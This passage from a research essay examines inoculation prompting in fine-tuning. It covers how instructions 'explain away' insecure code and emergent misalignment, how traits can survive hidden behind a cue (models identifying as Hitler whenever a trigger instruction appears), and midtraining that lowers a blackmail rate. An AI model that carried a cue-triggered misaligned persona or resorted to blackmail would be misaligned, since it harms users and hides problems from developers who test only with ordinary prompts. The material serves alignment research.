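| None | 50% | 90% |
| An irrelevant one | 50% | 90% |
| A weak hint to write insecure code | 25% | 50% |
| A clear instruction to write it | 10% | 10% |

If the instruction clearly asks for insecure code, a reader could not infer malice from even a large number of insecure programs, because malicious and benign programmers would write them equally often.

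*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies the same idea to the training signal. Let P₀ be the model's probabilities before fine-tuning, x a request, y a response and s the instruction. The instruction accounts for

log P₀(y | x, s) − log P₀(y | x)

and only the remainder is left for training to teach. If the model starts with the reader's beliefs, insecure code has a probability of 0.18 without an instruction and 0.90 with a clear one. The difference is 2.32 bits. The instruction therefore reduces the model's surprise at each insecure program from 2.47 bits to 0.15, and training has less reason to change the weights.

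The Spanish answers already existed when Tan and colleagues added the instruction, so the instruction didn't cause them, and a graph of how the data arose would have no arrow from one to the other. The arrow exists only in what the model has learned, which is that such instructions usually lead to such answers. If explaining away is the right account, inoculation works by giving the model a false but convincing cause for the answers.

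### Has the trait gone, or is it waiting for a cue?

Using insecure code, Tan and colleagues tested whether any unusual text in the training prompt would have the same effect, by making training look different from later use. An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code reduced emergent misalignment. A placebo with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors didn't, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. This agrees with the second row of the table.

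Another experiment kept an instruction's wording the same but changed what the model had learned to do in response to it. Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. "You are Bob" now worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but had no such effect on a model without the earlier training. This is some of the best evidence for explaining away, because only the model's expectations had changed. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and it is unclear why.

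The strength of the instruction matters too, as the last two rows of the table suggest. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Wichers and colleagues (2025) found that instructions tended to inoculate better if they brought out the unwanted trait more strongly before training. Such an instruction can be hard to write, because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may ignore it. *Inoculation Adapters* tried ten versions of one prompt and chose one that asked the model to play a wicked advisor.

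The model may still have learned the trait but show it only when the instruction is present. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took training data that led models to identify as Hitler and added an instruction to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have. The trained models identified as Hitler 90% of the time with the instruction and never without it.

The instruction alone can't plausibly explain that figure, because the instruction fits thousands of people and an untrained model would presumably choose someone else most of the time. The training must have taught the models whom to choose when given the instruction. Models trained with a different instruction, about adopting unexpected characters, still gave misaligned answers 6% of the time when that instruction was absent, compared with 11% for models trained without any inoculation. The rate rose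 when the researchers told the models to adopt the character of an "HHH" (helpful, honest and harmless) assistant.

A related method, described in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), has the same weakness. It uses an invented word to mark the training environment as a kind of quarantine. On questions similar to the training data, the trained model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt and 0.51 with a prompt that mentioned quarantine. On less similar questions, the scores were 0.17 and 0.37. The cues had this effect only after fine-tuning, so the model wasn't simply doing what the prompt suggested. Even a prompt that negated the instruction often brought out the bad behaviour, so the model seems to have been responding to the word more than to the meaning of the sentence.

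Explaining away and a hidden cue can therefore both be part of the answer. A hidden cue alone would not explain why a relevant instruction worked better than a meaningless string in every training example. Training also added to the instruction's original effect, which should not have happened if explaining away were the only cause. Most likely, a relevant instruction reduces how much the model has to learn, and the model ties much of what it does learn to that instruction. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary prompts could therefore miss most of the problem.

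### Training is not reading

The table of programmers describes an ideal reader who updates beliefs with Bayes' rule, as in the Bayesian account of in-context learning. Fine-tuning usually uses gradient descent instead, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss on the current examples. The weights need not represent the probability of malice, or change by the amount Bayes' rule would give.

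A model with a single weight shows the difference. Let the weight w start at 0, and let each training step move it halfway towards the example's value y:

w := w + ½ · (y − w)

This is gradient descent on the loss ½ · (w − y)² with a step size of ½. The weight starts at 0. If the examples are 1 and then 0, it goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In the opposite order, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. The ideal reader would reach the same belief in either order, because Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from the two examples. Training twice on the value 1 moves the weight to 0.5 and then to 0.75, whereas a reader learns nothing more from a record they know is an exact copy.

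Large models have billions of weights and take much smaller steps, so experiments are needed to show how much order matters in practice. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. This shows that earlier training affects what a model learns from later demonstrations. It doesn't isolate the effect of order, which would require training two models on the same documents and demonstrations in opposite orders.

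The result of Li and colleagues corresponds to the arrow W₀ → W in the graph. A Bayesian would call it a difference in prior beliefs, which is a useful but limited comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal states on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. But a developer can't read the prior probability of "honest about all failures" from the weights, and has to infer it from how the model behaves after training.

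The amount of data also doesn't measure the amount of evidence. In the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, 3 million tokens of advice did as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas. Adding constitution documents, up to about 350 million tokens, kept lowering the blackmail rate long after a reader would have learned what the constitution contains. Repeated exposure seems to change how readily the model acts on information, not just whether it has it.

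These differences make fine-tuning harder to study than prompting. A researcher can test whether a detail in a prompt matters by changing it and running the same model again, but testing a detail in the training data means training another model, and probably several. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, for example, the effect of replacing the invented word with English synonyms varied widely between models that differed only in their random seed.
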